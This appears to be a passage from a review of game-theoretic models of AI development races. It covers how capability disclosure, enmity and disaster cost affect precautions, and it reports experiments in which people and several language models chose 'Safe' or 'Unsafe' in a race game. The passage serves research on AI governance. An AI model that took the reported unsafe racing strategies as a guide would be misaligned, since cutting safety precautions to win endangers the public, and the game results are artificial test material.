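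When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take few precautions, and stronger teams cut theirs to stay ahead. In the founding model, even a team with the highest possible capability takes no more precautions than it would if it knew no team's capability, including its own. Having no information is therefore always at least as safe as having private information. It is also at least as safe as having public information. When capabilities are public, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), so the average safety level is at most μ/(e(n + 1)), while teams with no information choose μ/(en) or full precautions.

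### Public or private information

Under the same formulas, more knowledge can also reduce danger. When μ is no greater than the enmity e, and e is below 1, public information is safer than private information for any number of teams. At e = 1, the two are equally dangerous as long as μ is at most 1.

At e = 1, public and private information are equally dangerous because the winner ends up with the same score on average. Under public information, the leader takes precautions until its score falls to its best rival's capability. Under private information, the leader doesn't know that capability, so it aims for the average capability that rival would have if it were weaker than the leader. When μ is above 1, public information is more dangerous because some leads are greater than one point, and the leader can't use the excess once it takes full precautions.

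Lower enmity helps more when teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind and does not much mind losing won't try to overtake the leader.

The next table gives, for two teams, the capability range above which public information becomes riskier than private information.

| Enmity (e) | Public information is riskier when μ is above | Disaster risk at that μ |
|---|---|---|
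| 0.1 | 4.1 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 49% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 67% |

At an enmity of e = 0.5, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when μ = 1 but raises it from 8% to 16% when μ = 3. Armstrong and colleagues explain that secrecy is safer at high μ because, when capabilities are private, a careless winner is possible only if all n teams are weak, and the chance of that is proportional to 1/μⁿ. When capabilities are public, a careless winner is possible if the second team is close to the first, and the chance of that is proportional to 1/μ. Unless enmity is high, secrecy therefore helps only in races that are already fairly safe.

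Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of their paper that public information can be safer when μ and e are low, so the general statement in their abstract is too strong. The comparison also depends on which equilibrium the teams reach. In the most dangerous one, the 42% rises to 67%, which is worse than under private information.

Even the advantage of complete ignorance depends on the assumption that all capabilities up to μ are equally likely. In a calculation that is not from the published papers, two teams have maximum enmity and draw their capabilities from a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and a minimum of 0.4. The risk is highest with no information, at 75%, compared with 65% with private information and 66% with public information. The best team is often far ahead in such a race, but it can be more careful only if it has some idea that it is strong.

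### Races with some luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues study how the comparison changes when the team with the better score does not always win. In their two-state model, revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they are far apart in capability, but to cut their precautions sharply if they are close. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, m.

They prove that no information is always at least as safe as private information, whatever the value of m. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on m. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and riskier above that. When luck plays no part, the founding model's formulas give both conditions the same 49% risk at these values.

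Luck helps most between states that know they are equally capable, which is also where public information does the most harm. At e = 0.9, their safety level is zero without luck, 0.11 when m is 20 and 0.44 when m is 5. Under private information, much of the danger comes from weak states, and they respond more slowly as luck becomes more important.

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that public information is less risky except when decisiveness is high. It is hard to say whether a decisiveness of m = 6 is high, because a state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins only 65% of the time, but a state that drops all its precautions beats an equally capable, fully careful rival 99.8% of the time. High decisiveness also doesn't always make public information riskier. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, public information is safer even when luck plays no part.

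Their advice depends on the stage of research. Early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, openness stops weak states from gambling. Near the end, or in a well-established field, secrecy may prevent a race to the bottom. This would be difficult to follow in practice, because states that have been open for years cannot easily hide their progress from rivals.

### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with one case for each combination of a small or large gap and private or public information.

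- Large gap, private information: in the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. In 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only four, when it had 40 itself.
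- Large gap, public information: most states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and did not try to catch up.
- Small gap, public information: the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union had made more progress than the US government thought. President Eisenhower then gave priority to the delayed American satellite project.
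- Small gap, private information: South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

The missile case is the most useful for policy, because accurate information might have prevented an expensive build-up, but it does not fit the model well. The Air Force had a specific but wrong estimate of its rival, rather than just a lack of information, and in the model a state that believes it is hopelessly behind should compete less. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also gives reason to doubt that laggards become more cautious when they can see their position. South Africa is an odd example of a small gap, since it was far behind both superpowers. In all four cases, the evidence is mostly about how fast states built something, with little about how carefully they did it.

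### Publishing the findings themselves

A lab can reveal how capable it is without revealing how it got there. Gan considers labs that also publish all their capability findings immediately, an ideal form of open source in which every lab works from the same frontier.

When labs share a research frontier, none can get ahead, so going faster doesn't improve a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. Each lab also has to take into account all the danger its own research adds. With three equal labs, a lab that does a little more research moves the frontier a third as far as if all three had done so. This brings a third of the gain in time and a third of the added hazard, so the lab faces the same trade-off between them as under a common rule. In equilibrium, the labs slow to the pace of the common rule, which in Gan's calibration lowers the risk of disaster from 75% to 6%.

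Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this:

- They come with a lag, which gives the publishing lab a head start.
- Labs keep some of their research private, and can still use it to get ahead.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too, and the model leaves them out.

The second problem is hard to avoid because any lab moving at the common rule's pace would have a strong reason to speed up if it could gain a private lead. Gan treats the result as a benchmark and does not claim that labs would stay open without enforcement.

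The founding model seems to imply the opposite. If all the teams published everything they knew, their capabilities would be nearly equal. Knowing this, and with luck playing no part, they would take almost no precautions. The models differ because equal teams in the founding model can still get ahead by cutting precautions, while labs in Gan's ideal case have no way to get ahead. Publishing capability findings would therefore be dangerous if labs could still win by testing less or releasing sooner.

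### Warnings that reveal progress

Labs may also reveal their progress when they only want to report a danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and began helping defenders fix them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026) uses this episode to introduce a model of such warnings in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, but notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

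In Ding's model, a lab that finds a dangerous capability can publish only proof of the danger. Defenders then take protective measures. A rival can also infer that the lab is probably advanced, because more advanced projects find such dangers more often, and may speed up its own research to catch up. Advanced labs have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

In one numerical example, 18% of advanced labs with a dangerous finding publish a warning, compared with 28% of less advanced labs. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly, because the protective measures lower it more than the faster research raises it. If an outside reward for reporting becomes too large, the rival speeds up after every warning and the risk rises. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because a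 lab that shares in the harm from an accident accepts the disadvantages of issuing a warning only if the warning lowers the risk.

Ding finds that a confidential channel to defenders works better than public warnings alone. In the example, the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8% when a channel is added, even though the channel reaches fewer defenders. The reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large, though still only 0.16 percentage points. These results apply when the rival has a chance of catching up. If the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, much as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

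### Disclosing capability and disclosing safety effort

Some companies now disclose their models' capabilities in the hope of slowing down together. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures on OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. He accepted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He proposes that labs adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

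If the figures show that the companies are close and no limits follow, the race models suggest there will be more pressure on safety. The case for disclosure is stronger if the companies can respond to one another, which the founding model does not allow. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and deployment comes six months after development, a firm that secretly races can gain three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival notices. When the risk of disaster is moderate, firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay in seeing a rival's progress is short enough. When the risk is very low, they race however short the delay is, and when it is high enough, they can hold back even if the delay is long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside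 evaluators inside the firms could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

Disclosing safety effort is a different policy from disclosing capabilities. Gan points out that monitoring how much computing power a lab uses for safety does not make its findings public. Such monitoring need not help a rival catch up, and it can correct a leader's mistaken belief that the laggard is reckless.

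Disclosure could do more if it showed a commitment that the laggard could not reverse. This example extends the founding model and is not from the published papers. Suppose that capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 are public and enmity is e = 0.5. In the usual equilibrium, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the leader and laggard expect payoffs of 0.4 and 0.2. If the laggard first binds itself to full precautions, and the leader can verify this, the leader can take full precautions too and still win. The payoffs rise to 1 and 0.5, and there is no risk of disaster. But if the laggard can still change its mind, it will cut its safety level to 0.79 and win. So a report on a lab's current safety spending would not be enough to reassure the leader.

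## When disaster is worse than losing

Most of the races described so far go badly because teams hate to lose. But a disaster could be much worse than losing, and a state that cares about its own survival has no obvious reason to risk one to beat a rival. If both sides see this, each should be willing to hold back as long as the other does, and only mistrust would keep the race going. This is the main objection to the race models' pessimistic conclusions, and whether it holds depends on which of two simple games the teams are playing.

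### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem

In both games, two states choose at the same time whether to pause or to race. The table ranks the outcomes for one state, from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 2 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 3 | 2 |
| Both states race | 1 | 1 |
| This state pauses alone | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer a mutual pause, and neither can rely on a promise to pause because the other would gain by breaking it. In a trust problem, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and a state races only if it expects its rival to race.

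In both games, the worst outcome for a state is to pause alone. People who defend racing often point to this danger. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Because the warning applies to both games, we can't use it to tell which one the states are in. That depends on whether a state would rather race alone than have both pause.

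In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a US race to build superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at almost all cognitive tasks, also give reasons against racing. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. If so, a rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project is complete. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

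In one of their examples, whether the United States should build superintelligence depends on how China would respond to a pause. The United States believes that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. But if a US pause would lead China to pause as well, the 20% falls towards zero and the United States does better to wait.

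Katzke and Futerman conclude that states can avoid the race if they can verify each other's restraint. They expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That distinction is doubtful at present, since companies develop the most advanced systems largely as commercial products.

They also write that a "non-negligible" probability of these dangers is enough for both states to prefer restraint, but this claim is too strong. Suppose that a safe victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and a disaster −C. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, so the pause is worth 0.5 to each. If one races alone, it is certain to win but causes a disaster with probability p, so its expected payoff is 1 − p − pC. It prefers the mutual pause only if p is above 1/(2(1 + C)). At C = 1 the risk has to be above 25%, and at C =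 9 above 5%. A risk of 1% would be enough only if C were above 49.

### Four possible worlds

In the two-state model of Roussel and colleagues, racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. A state that pauses takes the slow, safe route and can still win. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a disaster. W is again the winner's advantage, and σ is the uncertainty about the technology.

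Depending on these numbers and the gap in capability, the states are in one of four "worlds":

- In *Preemption*, the only equilibrium is for both to race.
- In *Trust*, both pausing and both racing are equilibria.
- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause.
- In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

If the states are equally capable, which world they are in depends on how bad a disaster is. The next table applies the paper's formulas to its three plotted combinations of W and σ.

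| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Between the two limits, the states have a trust problem. In the first row, this problem arises when disaster is from about one and a half to nine times as bad as victory is good.

If the frontrunner is 0.2 ahead in capability, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, both states race when C is below 1.35 and both pause when C is above 3.56. In between, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, so the laggard races. More trust would not help there, because the laggard already knows that its rival will pause.

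Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite surveys, open letters and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but C is the harm of a disaster relative to the benefit of winning, so a government that comes to see AI as both more dangerous and more valuable may be no closer to pausing.

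### The same race in different units

In the founding model, a disaster is worse than defeat whenever enmity is below 1. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless present the disaster cost C as a departure from that model, writing that without C a disaster could be at most as bad as subordination to a rival. A change of units, which does not come from the published papers, shows that the founding model covers any value of C.

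Suppose that a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory 1 − e and a disaster −C. A team's preferences stay the same if we add the same number to every payoff, or divide every payoff by the same positive number. Adding C makes the payoffs 1 + C, 1 − e + C and 0. Dividing by 1 + C then gives

1, 1 − e/(1 + C) and 0

These are the founding model's payoffs with an enmity of e/(1 + C) instead of e, so all its formulas for safety and risk still hold. With five teams, no information, μ = 0.3 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.06 at C = 0. Raising C to 9 lowers effective enmity to 0.1 and raises the safety level to 0.6.

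The next table gives the disaster risk for the same five teams under each information condition.

| Cost of disaster (C) | Effective enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

Teams are more careful when a disaster is worse, but closely matched teams may still take large risks even when a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. With private information, the risk stays above 75% however bad a disaster is, for the same reason that low enmity does not remove it.

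The same change of units works in the model of Roussel and colleagues. All their limits depend on W and C only through W/(1 + C), so doubling 1 + C has the same effect on the states' choices as halving W. Their model differs from the founding model in adding luck and an all-or-nothing choice. Emery-Xu and colleagues had already added luck in the same form, with decisiveness m equal to 1/σ.

### What the all-or-nothing choice changes

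The all-or-nothing choice creates the trust problem. If two states know they are equally capable and can choose any safety level, the only equilibrium without randomisation is the one Emery-Xu and colleagues found, with a safety level of 2/(me). With m = 10 and effective enmity e = 1/(1 + C), this is 0.2 × (1 + C), up to a maximum of 1. The table compares the two versions of the game.

| Cost of disaster (C) | Only pausing or racing | Any safety level |
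|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race, 15% risk | 60% risk |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, 0% or 15% risk | 40% risk |
| 6 | Both pause or both race, 0% or 15% risk | 0% risk |
| 9 | Both pause, 0% risk | 0% risk |

At C = 2, a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each state. A state that breaks the pause by racing at a safety level of 0.85 expects only 0.45, so the pause holds as long as smaller cuts in safety are impossible. If a state could cut its safety level to 0.95, it would expect 0.53 and gain by breaking the pause. An agreement that detects open racing but not slightly weaker testing could therefore fail.

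At C = 6, the all-or-nothing choice does harm because it keeps both states racing. If both race, each expects a payoff of −0.47. A state that paused alone would expect −0.55, because it would probably lose to a careless rival. But a state that raised its safety level slightly, from 0.85 to 0.90, would expect −0.45. Its rival would then have a similar reason to be more careful, and the two could reach full precautions in small steps.

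### Racing at an expected loss

Teams can enter a race that leaves them worse off even when they fully account for the harm a disaster would do them. In the example with five teams, no information and C = 9, each team has a one in five chance of winning and the disaster risk is 40%. Each team's expected payoff is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.48, compared with 0 for certain defeat by a fully careful rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms race at an expected loss when the number of firms exceeds a critical value.

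Tan goes further and argues that the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to race. In this model, two players can deploy AGI with a value of V. The first to do so pays a cost I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the other player, the follower, gets a share S of the value. If not, both suffer a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

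follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the leader expects a gain only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

If S = 0, π = 0.8 and I = 1, leading is better than following when V is above 1.25. The leader expects a gain only if V is above 3.75 when D = 10, or above 26.25 when D = 100, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region. With V = 2 and D = 10, the leader expects −1.4 and the follower −2, so leading is better even though the leader expects a loss.

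The disaster cancels out only if its probability is the same whoever deploys. In the founding model, the probability depends on the winner's own precautions, so a worse disaster makes teams more careful. Tan also considers players who each believe they are safer than the other, in which case a worse disaster makes them hurry. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. With D = 10, beating the rival prevents an expected loss of 1, which is enough to offset the whole cost of deployment, so the value at which the player prefers to lead falls from 1.25 to zero. If both players think this way, both will rush, even though at least one of them is wrong.

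### What a player expects if it waits

Tan's result and the trust view rest on different assumptions about the rival. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default, so a player that waits becomes the follower and faces the same risk of disaster. In the trust view, the rival might wait too.

Adding this possibility to Tan's example, a step that is not in the paper, turns it into a trust problem. Suppose that if both players wait, neither ever deploys and both get 0. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. With V = 2 and D = 10, a player expects the following payoffs:

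| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Player waits | 0 | −2 |
| Player deploys | −1.4 | −1.7 |

Here and throughout the suicide region, a player does best to wait if its rival waits and to deploy if its rival deploys. At V = 4, the leader would expect a gain of 0.2, so a player would deploy even if its rival waited. Each would then expect −0.9, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Raising D from 10 to 12 would remove the leader's expected gain and make the game a trust problem again. A worse disaster can therefore make restraint possible, but only if each player believes that the other might wait.

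Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence supports the same conclusion. A state that does not strike first can expect to survive if its enemy also holds back. The harm from the disaster then no longer cancels out, so a worse war makes a first strike less attractive.

Sharing the prize helps even if the rival is certain to deploy. Tan finds that a large enough share for the follower eliminates the suicide region. In the example, the formulas imply that the required share is 40% at D = 10 and about 49% at D = 100. At those shares, a player gains by leading only when the expected benefit of deployment outweighs the expected harm.

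### Races in which teams can respond

A model in which each side chooses only once cannot show whether one side would stop if it saw the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh examine this question in two models of rival firms.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, and that a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits but does them no other harm. At top speed, a firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

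Suppose that the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, and that firms respond only to the current state of the race. The equilibria then depend on two limits:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with safety research cannot keep pace with it indefinitely.
- Between this limit and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria.
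- Above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 30% a year and β = 20% a year, the limits are 5% and 15% a year. If both firms race instead of keeping to half speed, each firm's profit grows five percentage points faster, so a hazard below 5% is worth accepting. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 15 points of growth. At a hazard of 10%, both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but neither wants to slow down alone. The firms have this trust problem at any hazard between the two limits. The limits differ because each firm's progress hurts the other, and they would be the same if β were zero.

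Restraint also has to begin early enough. Even under the strategies that can support a slower pace, a leader whose AI is already far ahead of safety research keeps racing, because slowing down would mean giving up too much growth and living with too much danger while safety caught up.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again and that the danger comes only from developing the technology further. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms are rational and see at once when a rival stops, the race does not go past a certain point in any equilibrium. This is the point where the danger first outweighs what a firm would gain by continuing after an equally advanced rival had stopped. A firm can safely stop there because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

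If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, racing forever can also be an equilibrium. In one example, the hazard rate is 1. If the rates are annual, this means a 63% chance of disaster within a year, and endless racing is an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. When the technology is this dangerous and both firms are known to be rational, even slow monitoring is enough to rule out that equilibrium.

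Doubts about the rival do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. In the same example with an average detection time of two years, their formulas give these results:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms stop at once, or both firms race until disaster |
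| Above 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and endless racing between two of them becomes less likely as trust rises |

If each firm has a 50% chance of being rational, two rational firms race forever in at most 4.4% of cases. Little trust is needed because the hazard is so high. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, every equilibrium is an endless race until the chance that each firm is rational reaches about 38%. Tan's default treats the rival as certain to accelerate, which is the same as having no trust, and in that case too the firms race to disaster.

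Faster detection does not always help. If firms plan to stop at the same moment, each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster detection adds to the temptation by shortening the wait. In the example, if the rival has about an 8% chance of being rational, rational firms can agree to stop together when detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, but not when it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years. Below about seven months, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon.

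A higher hazard can also prolong the race if it remains after development stops, because firms that already expect a disaster have less future profit to protect. Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm then compares its gain from further progress with the increase in hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the same increase counts two and a half times as much when the existing hazard is 10% a year as when it is 40%.

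### Waiting for a rival to go first

The waiting that Choi and colleagues describe can make firms too cautious even from their own point of view. A firm that waits can test its system privately and learn from what happens to its rival's system if the rival deploys first.

Suppose that the firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with equal probability. In each of two periods, the market is worth 1 if the technology is safe, and an unsafe system costs the industry 1.4 in liability. Private tests detect 80% of unsafe systems, and a firm that deploys first keeps 55% of the market when the other joins. The formulas of Choi and colleagues then give these expected profits for one firm:

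| | Rival deploys now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm deploys now | 0.150 | 0.075 |
| Firm waits | 0.225 | 0.124 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by waiting, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both deployed now, because they would find out for certain whether the technology was safe.

When private tests are perfect, a firm learns nothing extra from its rival, and competition can only make firms deploy too early. Suppose deploying now brings an expected loss of 0.2 to the industry in the first period, and getting ahead of the rival is worth 0.15. A firm that deployed alone would bear the whole loss, which is more than it would gain, so it waits if its rival waits. If the rival deploys, the firm would bear only half the loss, or 0.1, so joining is worth 0.05 more than waiting. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by the fear of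 missing out. It is another trust problem, since both firms would earn more if both waited than if both deployed.

In this model, firms wait too long if they wait longer than would maximise their joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that if an accident would do great harm to the public, society is usually best off when neither firm deploys early. The incentive to wait also depends on the deploying firm bearing the losses from its own accident while the other firm learns by watching.

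## What experiments and developers' conduct show

The available evidence on whether developers respond to payoffs as the race models predict comes from small games played by people and language models, and from what AI companies have done so far. Nobody can rerun the AI race with different payoffs to test the predictions directly.

### A race with two choices

Both experiments below use a game from *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and three co-authors. In each round of a race, a team chooses Safe or Unsafe. A safe team pays a cost and moves one step. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves further, usually 1.5 steps. The teams share some revenue in every round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. A team that has chosen Unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and the risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe.

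Over a whole race, the share of safe rounds works much like a continuous safety level. But a team can respond to its rival's earlier choices, which the founding model does not allow. Also, in the main version, a setback harms only the team that took the risk. A loser gets none of the prize whether or not the winner has a setback, which corresponds to an enmity of 1 in the founding model.

Han and co-authors simulate a population in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Suppose that the prize is far larger than the revenue from each round, that an unsafe team moves v times as fast as a safe one, and that a team that is always unsafe has a setback with probability p. Two unsafe teams would share the prize v times as soon as two safe teams, but each would keep its half only with probability 1 − p. Both would therefore do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/v.

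That is not enough to make them safe, because an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one. A team equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival does better by being safe only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). At v = 1.5, the two limits on p are 33% and 78%. Between them, the population ends up unsafe although everyone would earn more if all were safe. This range widens with more teams, and for five teams the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 94%.

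These results assume that every team competes with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead let a few teams compete with many rivals and most teams with only a few. Unsafe development then became less common in almost all the settings they tried. Placing the teams on a regular grid, where each had four rivals, changed very little.

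### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports an experiment with 471 people recruited online, of whom 340 finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were from South Africa. Each played a company racing against one other participant and was paid a fixed £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. The payoffs from each round were much smaller:

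- If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point.
- If both chose Unsafe, each got 2.
- If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6.

Only a player who won or tied could have a setback, and a player who had one lost all their points from the race. Before each choice, players could see both sides' last moves, points, risk and progress.

The experimenters varied only the maximum setback risk. The table compares what each player in a pair could expect from two fixed strategies with how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

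| Maximum setback risk | Points each if both are always safe | Points each if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

The experimenters had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices either.

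The 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe more often, but 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. Choosing Unsafe was also reasonable in the 10% group, since two unsafe players could expect to earn slightly more than two safe ones.

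People responded much less to the risk than the players in the experimenters' simulation did. When simulated players reliably copy successful strategies, they are almost always unsafe at risks of 10% and 60% and almost always safe at 90%. They become safe at 90% partly because losing is then better than tying. A player who starts safe against an always-unsafe rival and then matches it stays half a step behind and expects about 17 points, while two always-unsafe players tie and expect only 7 each. The simulation comes close to people's choices only if players copy success very unreliably.

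The rival's last move did predict people's choices. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also chose it somewhat more often in later rounds.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result is only just statistically significant, and only if the analysis includes the player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experimenters found these patterns while exploring the data and warn against reading them as cause and effect. A player can fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than the rival, so the players who were behind were not a random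 group.

The result is still consistent with the prediction of Stafford and colleagues that a hostile laggard will gamble if it has a reasonable chance of winning. It is little evidence for or against the prediction of Emery-Xu and colleagues that a state far behind will compete less, because a player could lose at most half a step per round and the average race lasted fewer than ten rounds. Laggards in the experiment also had little to lose, since a player heading for defeat could expect perhaps 10 or 20 points and risked only those by gambling for 100. Players did not have to consider a disaster that would harm both sides.

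### Language models in the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how seven language models played the same two-player game against copies of themselves. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for five of the models, alongside the human results.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
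| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe in 22% and 33% of the first five rounds, respectively. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe when the risk was 10% and almost always safe when it was 90%, and its average implies that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. It played whichever of the two fixed strategies in the earlier table gives a pair a higher payoff at each level of risk.

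People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People played all eleven, while the two Claude models kept almost entirely to two. In the first five rounds, GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but it played differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of people's choices but was of little use in predicting the model's.

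Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. It is also uncertain how well some models follow the game. In a comprehension test, a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test and might well have done better.

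Only the two smallest OpenAI models played in larger groups, and neither became steadily less safe as the group grew:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% | 84% |

In the founding model, extra teams usually reduce safety. These races are poor evidence against that, because there were only ten for each combination of model, group size and risk, and the payoffs changed with group size. If everyone chooses Safe, each player gains 1 point per round in a group of two, gains nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 points in a group of five.

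In these larger groups, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, much as the human study would suggest. When the prompt included a risk-seeking executive, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because unsafe choices put a player in the lead. The human data have the same problem. To separate the effect of position on choices from the effect of choices on position, an experiment would have to give some players a head start at random.

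### What AI companies have done

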